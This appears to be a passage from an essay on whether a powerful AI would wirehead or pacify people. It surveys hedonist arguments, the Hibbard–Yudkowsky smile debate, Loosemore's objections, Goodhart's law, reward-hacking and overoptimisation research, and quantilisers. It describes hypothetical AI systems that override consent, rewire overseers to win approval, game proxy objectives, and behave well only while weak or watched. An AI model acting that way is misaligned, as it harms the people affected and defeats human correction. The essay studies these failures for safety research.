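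That reassurance makes the later approval worthless as evidence. If the AI can make people approve of any life, they will approve whether the life is good or bad for them. Their refusal beforehand is some evidence that the life would be bad, though perhaps not much. Suppose people refuse a strange new life 90% of the time when it would be bad for them and 60% of the time when it would be good, because they distrust anything strange. Someone who initially thought good and bad equally likely should, after hearing a refusal, put the chance that the life is bad at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

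A later judgement can count for more if the AI hasn't manufactured it. Suppose a woman spends a month in bliss, gets her old brain back with her memories intact, and asks to return. She has at least compared the two lives, though she might crave the bliss more than she enjoyed it, as Heath's patients may have done with their buttons. People living with Pearce's gradients could also give useful evidence. Some things would still feel worse to them than others, so unlike people in uniform bliss, they could notice if the change had been a mistake and say so.

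The earlier judgement also has the advantage of coming from the people who must decide what to build. If nobody now values a world of wireheads, the fact that its inhabitants would value it is no reason to create it. If it were, a world full of creatures who cared only about paperclips would be equally worth creating. This is the best reply to the case for bliss, but it concerns what people have reason to do, and a hedonist may still insist that they have reason to value something other than what they value now.

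The hedonist can also agree about the paperclips, since wanting is not the same as feeling. If the AI rewired a man to value agony, he would still be in agony, and that would be bad for him. A consistent hedonist therefore judges a life only by how it feels, not by whether people refuse it beforehand or approve of it afterwards. This position is coherent, but those who hold it can't rely on the popular reassurance that everyone would thank the AI afterwards.

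The person who judges a life of engineered bliss beforehand may not be the same person who judges it afterwards. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argues that the experience machine would have to alter people's minds drastically. An ordinary woman who was suddenly rushing up mountains and rivalling Proust as a novelist would notice something odd, unless the machine changed much of what she knew about herself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as a failure to accept the thought experiment, which implies that the user survives. Designers of a real AI can't just assume that she would. If the change ended her life and started another person's, her only judgement would be the refusal beforehand, and the approval afterwards would come from someone else.

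### The Saturation View

Someone could accept that every moment of bliss is good and still deny that a galaxy filled with the same moment would be the best future. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a theory of this kind, the Saturation View, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He pictures the possible kinds of well-being as a landscape that lives can light up. More lives of the same kind make their spot brighter, but its brightness approaches a limit it never reaches, so repeating the same kind of good adds less and less.

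One simple rule that fits this description is to count each repetition half as much as the one before. A hundred million identical minds with 1 unit of pleasure each would then be worth 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which is less than 2 in total. Ten thousand people in identical bliss at 50 units each would be worth less than 100, while the same people leading different ordinary lives at 10 units each would be worth 100,000. An AI that followed this rule would gain almost nothing by making more than a few identical pleasure loops.

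But if the AI could give each of the 10,000 people a different kind of bliss, the total would be 500,000, and it would wirehead them all. So the Saturation View rules out a future of identical loops, but not one of varied loops. The result therefore depends on what counts as a different kind. If changing one pixel of an experience makes a new kind, the AI can fill the universe with nearly identical loops. If kinds are broad, every sort of raw pleasure might fall in one small part of the landscape, and the AI would have to look elsewhere for most of the value.

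Broad kinds cause a different problem. One of Forethought's readers imagines a superb life that contains friendship, romance, sport, scholarship and art. If kinds are broad, that single life covers most of them, so copying it adds little, but there is little else worth adding. If kinds are narrow, a monk who spends his life on one style of painting adds something new, and so does every other specialist. The reader worries that the theory would then reward collecting permutations for their own sake.

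Others object that, under the Saturation View, a person's happiness adds less to the value of the world the more people have already felt the same kind, even though it feels no different to that person. One reader asks whether he matters less because he has an identical twin with a very similar life. Another points out that giving one person a new kind of small pleasure, such as the first M&M ever eaten, could count for more than giving perfect bliss to any number of people, if enough others had already felt that bliss. Under the halving rule, the thousandth person to receive it adds almost nothing.

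A related objection comes from comparing a world of identical, very happy people with a more varied world in which some of them are less happy. Moving to the varied world harms those people and benefits nobody. A Forethought reader cites Bostrom's remark in *Deep Utopia* that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at. But there may be a simpler reason to prefer the varied world. Another reader argues that if everyone is a copy of one person, the friends they remember don't exist, so their relationships are as false as those in Nozick's machine. The identical world would then be worse for the people in it, and we could prefer the varied one without assuming that variety is valuable in itself. A hedonist can't use this argument, because the false friendships feel just as good.

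A defender of the Saturation View could say that it ranks whole worlds and leaves open what we owe to any particular person. The twin would then be safe with a human who accepted the view but also believed in individual rights. But an AI whose only objective was to bring about the world the view ranks highest would have less reason to help him once his brother was happy.

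## Whether an AI that understands us would still do it

The most common objection to the worry that an AI would pacify humanity is that a machine clever enough to do so would surely know that nobody meant it to. Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued about this by email for ten days in June 2006, and much of the later debate covers the same points.

### Smiling faces

In 2001, Hibbard proposed in a computing journal that intelligent machines should feel "unconditional love for all humans". Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent ones as an innate emotion, so that people's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done. The more intelligent machines would also learn to predict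 future happiness.

Yudkowsky used this passage as a warning in a draft book chapter. He asked whether a powerful enough AI with such a recogniser at its core would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) objected in an email on 5 June that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which no molecular smiley would fool. He also complained that the chapter linked his idea to an unrelated, failed army experiment.

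In *Magical Categories*, his later public answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky retells the story of an experiment that he admits may never have happened. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

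A bigger network wouldn't have helped, because nothing in the photographs shows whether the researchers want to detect tanks or weather. In an email on 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) imagined researchers who wanted a weather detector, trained a network on the same photographs, and thought it stupid when it learned to detect tanks instead of clouds.

He therefore distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any superintelligence can tell a molecular smiley from a human smile, because the two images are different, but its objective may still count both as smiles. Suppose its training examples are three human smiles, labelled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labelled negative. Those labels fit both a rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that also accepts molecular smileys.

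Yudkowsky supports this by counting the possible rules. A black-and-white image of two by two pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 65,536 ways to sort those 16 into smiles and non-smiles. Labelling ten of the images still leaves 64 ways to sort the rest. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of 2^65,536. Which of the fitting rules the AI learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others. Examples alone therefore don't settle what the AI will count as a smile. The AI could still get it right, since its bias might well lead it to the rules that people prefer.

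Yudkowsky's point about timing is more worrying. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Yudkowsky wrote in an earlier email that once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smileys will matter more to the AI than the programmers' frantic frowns.

### Agreement with people

Hibbard had already changed his design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by the happiness that the first recognised. On 15 June, Hibbard argued that people rely on a broad consensus about how to classify things, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn that consensus. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human.

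Hibbard also accused Yudkowsky of inconsistency for imagining a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to distinguish a smiley from a person. That charge fails because the machine can distinguish them. But Hibbard's new design does improve on the old one, since people can keep correcting the AI as it meets new things. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would now need a concept of agreement, and might fill the galaxy with molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" This is possible, but Yudkowsky is assuming that the AI has learned a bad concept of agreement, which Hibbard denied.

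Yudkowsky's better argument, in *Magical Categories*, is that an AI that learned precisely what Hibbard means by a smile would still wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it could. Recognising smiles perfectly doesn't protect anyone if smiles aren't what people wanted more of. Bostrom later called this kind of failure perverse instantiation.

New technology also creates cases that the old examples don't cover. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. An AI trained on photographs of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't learn from them whether switching off her life support was murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. A person held in permanent bliss is a similar case. An AI that learned about happiness from ordinary people would have seen it only in people living ordinary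 lives, so it couldn't learn from those examples whether that kind of life mattered. Hibbard's AI could at least ask people about the new case before acting.

Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, said that an AI meeting Hibbard's conditions for a fair test of his idea would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Under those conditions, the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any human, and it would count dead people as having the lowest possible happiness, so that it gained nothing by killing the unhappy. It would also average happiness over people, give unhappiness extra weight, and model what made each person happy in the long term.

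Hibbard replied that most of us wouldn't recognise a person in that state as satisfied with life. We look for activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation, and the AI would learn to look for them too. He asked why it would do something people clearly didn't want. Powell answered that he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard said that what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions.

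Powell has the stronger argument. Hibbard's AI treats a woman's refusal as evidence about how she feels, so it would give the refusal little weight if it could predict that she would be delighted afterwards. Someone who cared about her consent would stop when she refused, whatever he predicted. Hibbard's standard does rule out the jars, because their occupants have no work or conversation. But it would allow an AI to alter her brain against her will if she remained active, loved and busy. If the AI also keeps relearning what happiness looks like from people it has altered, its standard could drift towards whatever is easiest to supply.

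### Knowing and caring

In a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI distinguished understanding a wish from caring about it. A genie may understand a wish better than the person who made it, bear that person no ill will, and still grant the wish disastrously because it is pursuing a different goal.

An AI can have an accurate model of V, the intended value, and still choose actions according to U, its objective. MIRI compares this to people who fully understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

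Bensinger argues that even an instruction to adopt better values, once the AI is clever enough to work out what they are, has to be written in code by programmers who don't yet understand human values themselves. They can't ask the finished superintelligence how to write its first version. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he says that their imperfect understanding continues to shape the AI's behavior long after the AI has understood what they wanted.

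Bensinger's argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. It doesn't establish how likely designers are to get the aims wrong, and it assumes they must write the objective before the machine understands anything.

### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore tries to show that a machine like Bensinger's genie couldn't exist. He imagines programmers telling an AI that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a design error that sets it against their intentions is a perfect example. They tell it that they are therefore calling off the dopamine drip. The drip scenario only works if the AI answers, "I don't care." He argues that such an AI must follow a Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which means that once it reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have been wrong.

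He thinks no intelligent machine could accept this doctrine, because it would know too much about its own weaknesses. It would know that its abstract concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short, so its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. "Happiness" is one of these vague concepts, and "the drip is the best way to make people happy" is the end of a long chain of reasoning. When everyone affected protests, it is sensible to infer that there was a mistake somewhere in that chain.

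*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply to Loosemore, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believes it. According to the reply, the AI would listen to the protests and update its beliefs, and would even notice that people were very unhappy in the last few seconds before the dopamine drip. It would carry on because, given its goal, nothing it had learned was a reason to stop.

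Someone else in the same discussion suggested that Loosemore's real target was "value infallibility". Suppose an AI's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a stored sample as closely as possible. It can accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong, but arguments about true happiness won't change its goal, because they aren't about brain chemistry. An AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy can discover that it misunderstood them, but no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

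Whether protests change an AI's choice can depend on its goal. In the made-up scores used again here, a planet of jars gets 10 and an elaborate utopia gets 9. One AI pursues pleasure, and the protests make it slightly less sure that the jars will work. If it now gives them a 95% chance of success and scores failure as 0, their expected score is 9.5, so it still chooses them. A second AI pursues whatever its programmers meant, and it starts out 95% sure that they meant pleasure. If they meant something richer, the jars score 0 and the utopia still scores 9. Before the protests, the jars' expected score is therefore 9.5, and this AI would choose them too. If the protests reduce its confidence to 50%, that score falls to 5 and it builds the utopia.

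Both AIs treated the protests as evidence, and neither thought itself infallible, but the evidence was relevant only to the second AI's goal. Loosemore's argument therefore works for an AI whose goal refers to people's intentions, but not for one that simply pursues pleasure. Building in uncertainty about the goal is a safeguard in its own right.

Loosemore would say that any competent designer would include the reference to intentions. He suggests "checking code", which compares the AI's motivations with what the programmers said they wanted. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring the programmers. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with its programmers before it acts would rewire their brains before asking.

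His question has a good answer only if the AI maximises checking. A strict rule to do nothing without permission would forbid the rewiring too, since rewiring is an action, but a score for approval would not forbid it. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* with an imaginary Outcome Pump, a device that resets time to bring about the future its user describes. It has an Emergency Regret Button, and futures in which the user presses it get a huge negative score. When a wish goes wrong and the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him before he can press it.

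Even the strict rule could fail if the changes came in small steps. People would happily accept slightly tastier food, then a slightly better mood, then a slightly better one still. An AI could ask honestly at every step and bring them to permanent bliss without anyone refusing, although they would have refused the whole series of changes if the AI had described it at the start.

In the discussion of his paper, Loosemore explained that the doctrine describes an AI that knows its plan is a catastrophe and that bad programming is to blame, but goes ahead because its designers hardwired it to. He conceded that some planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the behaviour he had criticised. He wasn't worried, because he thought a machine that behaved absurdly throughout its development would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

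This argument is better than the charge of incoherence because it is a claim about which machines people will succeed in building. It applies well to an AI with faulty beliefs, which would fail at most of what it tried. But an AI with accurate beliefs and a bad goal could do well in every test. Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser behaves well while it is weak because pleasing people is its only way to get smiles.

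### Many weak constraints

Loosemore blames the disaster scenarios on a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, which has explicit goal statements and assigns a number to how good each state of the world is. He proposes instead that a machine hold its values through "swarm relaxation", in which a great many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many of the weak constraints between them as they can, so that no single constraint decides the outcome. He counts people, about seven billion of them, as working general intelligences of this second kind, and knows of none built on the logical design.

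Suppose an AI has 1,000 equally weighted constraints. The jars satisfy 200 of them, mostly about pleasure and safety, and break 800 about company, work, consent and much else. If the designers got ten constraints wrong, the total would change by at most 1%, whereas one mistake can ruin everything if the AI has only one goal. The dispute over infallibility has overshadowed this advantage.

It isn't a guarantee, though, because constraints that the AI learned from the same examples may all contain the same mistake. An AI that could alter people might also satisfy the constraints about consent by altering people so that they consent. The seven billion people are weak evidence that such minds are safe, since many of them have forced things on others for their own good, and none has had the power of a superintelligence.

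Loosemore ends his paper by predicting that even the worst-designed logical AI would notice its flaw and rebuild itself as a swarm. This is the kind of categorical statement about what future AIs "will" do that he criticises at the start, and he gives no good reason to believe it. An AI that maximises pleasure would judge the new design by how much pleasure it produced, and a design that gave weight to people's objections would probably produce less.

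### What language models change

Large language models look more like Loosemore's swarm than like his logical AI. They are networks that learn from examples and take a great deal of context into account, and nobody writes a goal statement into them. They are also good at working out what people mean. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a user who wants his mother out of a burning building asks only that she end up far from its centre, which an explosion could achieve. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would easily have worked out what he wanted.

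Barnett argues that this should make MIRI more optimistic. He distinguishes writing down a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that function rates highly. He thinks MIRI used to call both tasks hard, and that GPT-4 shows the first to be easier than MIRI expected. Anyone can ask the model whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A machine that understood human values but lied about them, or kept silent, would be no use to people who wanted it to judge outcomes.

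He has some evidence about what MIRI used to think. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called the scene a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI. Bensinger has admitted that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science.

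That admission matters because Bensinger's argument depends on whether designers set the objective before or after the machine understands people. Designers who must write it before the machine understands anything have to spell out human values in code. They can instead use the machine's understanding if it comes first, though they still have to connect the objective to it correctly.

In Barnett's summary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger reply that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that choosing the values was perhaps 1% of the problem. Barnett calls his summary a caricature, but Soares himself has said that the "lion's share" of the difficulty is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all. On this view, a good answer from GPT-4 about the burning building was always to be expected, and it tells us little about what a more powerful system would pursue.

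Another reply is that a few lines of code could also call a random telephone number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. The comparison is a little unfair, since a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the plan, whereas a language model could follow all of the AI's reasoning. But it shows that a source of sensible moral opinions isn't yet a safe objective, because the opinions would also have to stay sensible when a powerful optimiser searched for whatever the model rated highest.

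Barnett's case is strong when it comes to the jars. An AI that scored futures by asking a model like GPT-4 would almost certainly learn that people don't want to sit in jars, and it would never receive the goal in MIRI's example, "maximise human happiness", without qualification. The case is weaker for milder outcomes that people disagree about. When Weijers offered people an experience machine that their families and friends had already entered, about two-thirds accepted. A model that judges as well as an average person would have no settled verdict on such a future, and even a slight preference would be enough for an optimiser to act on.

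Models may also really care about what they say they care about. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett admits that GPT-4 might only predict human morality, or might be lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises in AI much as it does in people, though he grants that this doesn't show smarter systems will be easy to align. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope similarly expects AI systems to occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, fairly close to ours, because they learn mostly from human writing.

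Perhaps an AI doesn't need to share people's values to leave them alone. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety will depend largely on AIs rejecting certain kinds of action, and less on their wanting the same long-term outcomes we do. An AI could then believe that people would be better off in bliss and still refuse to impose it without their consent. This answers Powell's complaint about Hibbard's design more directly than a better theory of happiness would.

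Asking a model whether it would wirehead people is a poor way to find out if it wants to. A model that cares about consent would say no, but so would one that merely knows what people like to hear. If 99% of the first kind and 95% of the second would say no, and the two kinds are equally likely to begin with, then hearing "no" raises the probability that the model cares from 50% to only about 51%, or 0.99/(0.99 + 0.95).

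A better test would make the model act when happiness and consent conflict. The model might run a simulated care home, with a score based on the residents' reported mood and control over a drug that cheers people up but that some residents have refused. The experimenters could vary how many points the model would lose by respecting the refusals, and whether it had reason to think that anyone was checking the doses. A model that respected the refusals throughout would provide much better evidence than one that only said it would. The evidence would still be limited, because the test would involve only a few simulated residents and Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser would also behave well while people could switch it off.

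## What hard optimisation does to an imperfect objective

An AI that took its objective from a language model's judgements would have a nearly correct objective. Whether that is good enough depends on what the objective gets wrong and how hard the AI searches for outcomes that score well. GreaterWrong's *Complexity of value*, an article on why human values are hard to specify, gives a pessimistic example. If an exact definition of worthwhile happiness took up 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, because the missing bytes might be the ones that require somebody to be conscious. Nobody has measured this, and many omissions would matter far less. For example, an AI that understood everything except people's taste in music could still give them good lives.

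### Why the best-scoring outcome is often extreme

In AI alignment, edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring outcome to lie at an extreme that the designers would find weird. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* credits part of the explanation to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising some features of an outcome tends to push the others to extremes. This is why the smiley faces in Yudkowsky's warning are molecular, since smaller faces leave room for more, and why Williamson's humanoids, which care only about safety, leave people almost no freedom.

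An AI tends towards the oddest way of meeting an ambiguous objective because it searches for the highest score. If it instead picked at random from everything that counts as a smile, it might pick an odd one, but it wouldn't tend to pick the oddest. Giving up something the objective leaves out doesn't lower the AI's score, and usually frees resources for something that counts.

Forbidding one extreme often leads an AI to another. In Arbital's version of the cauldron scene from *Fantasia*, an AI floods the workplace, so its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI then uses its 50 kilograms to build machines that build more machines, and these flood the workplace instead.

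### Pleasure and autonomy

A small example shows how such an AI can look helpful before it does harm. Suppose a community divides 100 units of resources between pleasure, p, and autonomy, a, so that p + a = 100. The intended value is V = ln p + ln a, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either good therefore adds less value than the one before, and running out of either is ruinous. The designers forget autonomy, so the AI maximises U = ln p. The community starts at p = 10.

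| Pleasure | Autonomy | Objective U | Intended value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | about 0 |

Up to p = 50, everything the AI does is good for people, and anyone checking its work would see V rise along with U. After that, the AI does harm, but people remain better off than at the start until p passes 90. The last step in the table raises U by 0.01 and lowers V by 4.6. If the AI goes further, V keeps falling without limit.

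An AI too weak to push p above 40 would pass every test the designers could give it, just as Yudkowsky's smile-maximiser behaves well while it is weak.

Giving autonomy too little weight is less harmful than leaving it out. If the AI maximises ln p + w ln a, it settles at p = 100/(1 + w). When autonomy gets half the weight it should (w = 0.5), V is 7.71, close to the best possible. When it gets a tenth, V is 6.72, slightly worse than at the start. But this tolerance depends on the logarithms, so the size of a mistake in the objective is a poor guide to the harm it will do. An AI that maximised 1.01p + a would put all 100 units into pleasure, even though its weights differ by only 1%.

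### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The example illustrates Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose an AI compares thousands of plans, and each plan's score is its true value plus a random error. The top-scoring plan is probably good, but its error has probably also raised its score. If errors vary as much as true values do, and both follow bell curves, then on average only half of the top plan's apparent advantage is real. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. It does little harm on its own, though, since the top-scoring plan is still the best choice given the scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats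 it as the easiest variant to correct, because the AI can discount high scores in advance.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves the world outside the range in which the proxy worked. A wind gauge may give good readings in ordinary weather but read too low in a gale stronger than it was built for. Pleasure may likewise be a good guide to how well any life led so far has gone, but life in a jar is far outside that range. This variant is the most worrying for a friendly AI because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, the change in behaviour can be sharp, with little or no warning.

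In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades hasn't taught them anything, and an AI that paralyses people's faces into smiles hasn't made them happier. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. If an AI gave the most help to those who reported the most misery, people would have a reason to exaggerate.

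### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that the kind of harm in the pleasure and autonomy example happens under fairly general conditions. In its model, the world has several attributes, such as comfort or freedom, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so no one can increase all the attributes forever. The AI's objective rises with some of these attributes and leaves out at least one.

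If the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the AI could take a little more from one of them and spend it on an attribute in its objective. This final state isn't necessarily terrible, since the minimum might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify two conditions under which the AI eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. First, a world that is lopsided enough must be either impossible or very bad. This holds if, for example, each attribute has diminishing returns and a few technical assumptions are met. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

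The second condition matters in practice. If a law that the AI couldn't change guaranteed people 20 units of autonomy, the AI in the example would stop at p = 80. V would then be 7.38, which is better than at the start, even though the AI's objective still gave no weight to autonomy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the algorithm's objective includes only two of the four. Whichever two they choose, the algorithm eventually leaves them worse off than before.

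They also show that people can avoid this by updating the objective as they go, telling the AI at each stage to pursue whatever would then benefit them most per unit of resources. At p = 10, an extra unit of pleasure adds about nine times as much to V as the lost unit of autonomy takes away, so people would ask for more pleasure. At p = 50, the gain and loss are equal, so they would tell the AI to stop. This is guaranteed to work only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and lets them change its objective.

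### When a proxy can't mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy, or simplified objective, unhackable if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy score while lowering the intended value. This condition is very hard to meet when policies can involve chance.

Suppose an AI could bring about a utopia, an ordinary world or a disaster. V scores these outcomes 10, 6 and 0, while U scores them 10, 3 and 0, so U ranks them correctly. A coin toss between the utopia and the disaster scores 5 on average under both. An AI guided by U would choose the coin toss over the ordinary world, because 5 is more than 3, even though the ordinary world is better under V, where it scores 6.

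Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an AI can choose any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as V does, or if either the proxy or V rates every policy the same. This remains true when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered. Their proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which rewards depend only on the current state and action.

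When an AI has a finite list of policies to choose from, some useful simplifications of its objective are safe. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. The owner can safely leave the kitchen out of the objective, because the robot will never get a higher score by cleaning fewer rooms. But if the objective includes only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

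A hackable proxy doesn't always lead to harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counts policies an AI is unlikely to find, such as ones that would be wonderful for people but score badly on the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, on which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than some ordinary baseline, such as typical human driving. If the baseline in the pleasure and autonomy example is the community's starting point, hacking begins at p = 90, although U and V start to diverge at 50.

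### Rare but enormous errors

The harm sometimes depends on how an objective's errors are distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the objective as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. They distinguish light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, from heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would predict.

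As a simplified example, suppose the true values of an AI's possible plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The AI scores each plan at its true value, except that a fault adds 1,000 to the scores of one plan in a million. About 97% of the plans that score above 4 are scored correctly. But about 99.9% of those that score above 6 are there because of the fault, and on average these are no better than a plan picked at random. An AI that raised its minimum score from 4 to 6 would therefore lose nearly all the benefit of searching.

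Kwa and colleagues prove something similar for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of V. As the AI demands higher and higher scores, the average V of the plans it accepts falls back to the average for all plans, provided that very high true values are much rarer than very large errors. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, and V has no upper limit, the average V of accepted plans instead rises without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also conclude that the tails determine the outcome. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when optimising too hard is useless and a strong one when it does harm.

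The result for light tails gives little reassurance about wireheading, because it requires the error to be independent of V. In the pleasure and autonomy example, the error is −ln a, so it is largest when people have the least autonomy. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of V, yet hard optimisation gains nothing because the spread of the errors depends on V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence.

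### Measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often train these with a reward model, a network that scores responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) in place of people and treated its scores as the gold standard. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

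They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it gets higher scores from the proxy. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence. This looks at how many times likelier the new system is than the old one to produce each response, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new system's responses. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score roughly follows

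best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results for n up to 60,000.

Random noise can't fully explain these curves, because noise alone would slow the gold score's rise but not make it fall. Larger proxies and more data improved the results. Penalising the language model for moving too far from the original had much the same effect as stopping training early. All the language models belonged to the GPT-3 family, which is now old. The gold standard was also a network, so the experiment couldn't show how people would have judged the responses.

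Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the responses in that study.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation is worthwhile with a given amount of data. They used a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, the permitted KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their formula, which fitted the results closely, implies that further optimisation soon stops helping unless the data improve, and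 that adding data helps slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the limit set by the data by only about 41%.

That limit applies to the benefits of optimisation, and we can infer little from it about the possible harm. The theory behind it assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently from a bell curve, with no rare catastrophes hidden among the high-scoring responses. Aouad and colleagues mention a similar 2026 model by Marklund and co-authors in which an AI's optimisation over a large set of outcomes probably ends in catastrophe.

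### Quantilisers

If hard search causes the damage, designers could make the AI search less hard. One proposal, Jessica Taylor's 2016 quantiliser, picks at random from the best actions an ordinary person might take, instead of looking for the single best action.

Let g(x) be the probability that an ordinary person in the AI's position would take action x. The quantiliser ranks the actions by U and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, choosing each with probability g(x)/q so that the probabilities add up to 1. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it would be for an ordinary person. If ordinary people cause a disaster with probability D, the quantiliser causes one with probability at most D/q. When D is one in a million and q is 0.01, this limit is one in 10,000.

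This bound holds however bad the objective is, even if every disastrous action scores near the top. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker, because it applies to an average over everything the AI does. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a divergence of at most 4.6. But an AI restricted only to a divergence of 4.6 or less could cause the same disaster with a probability of about 38%.

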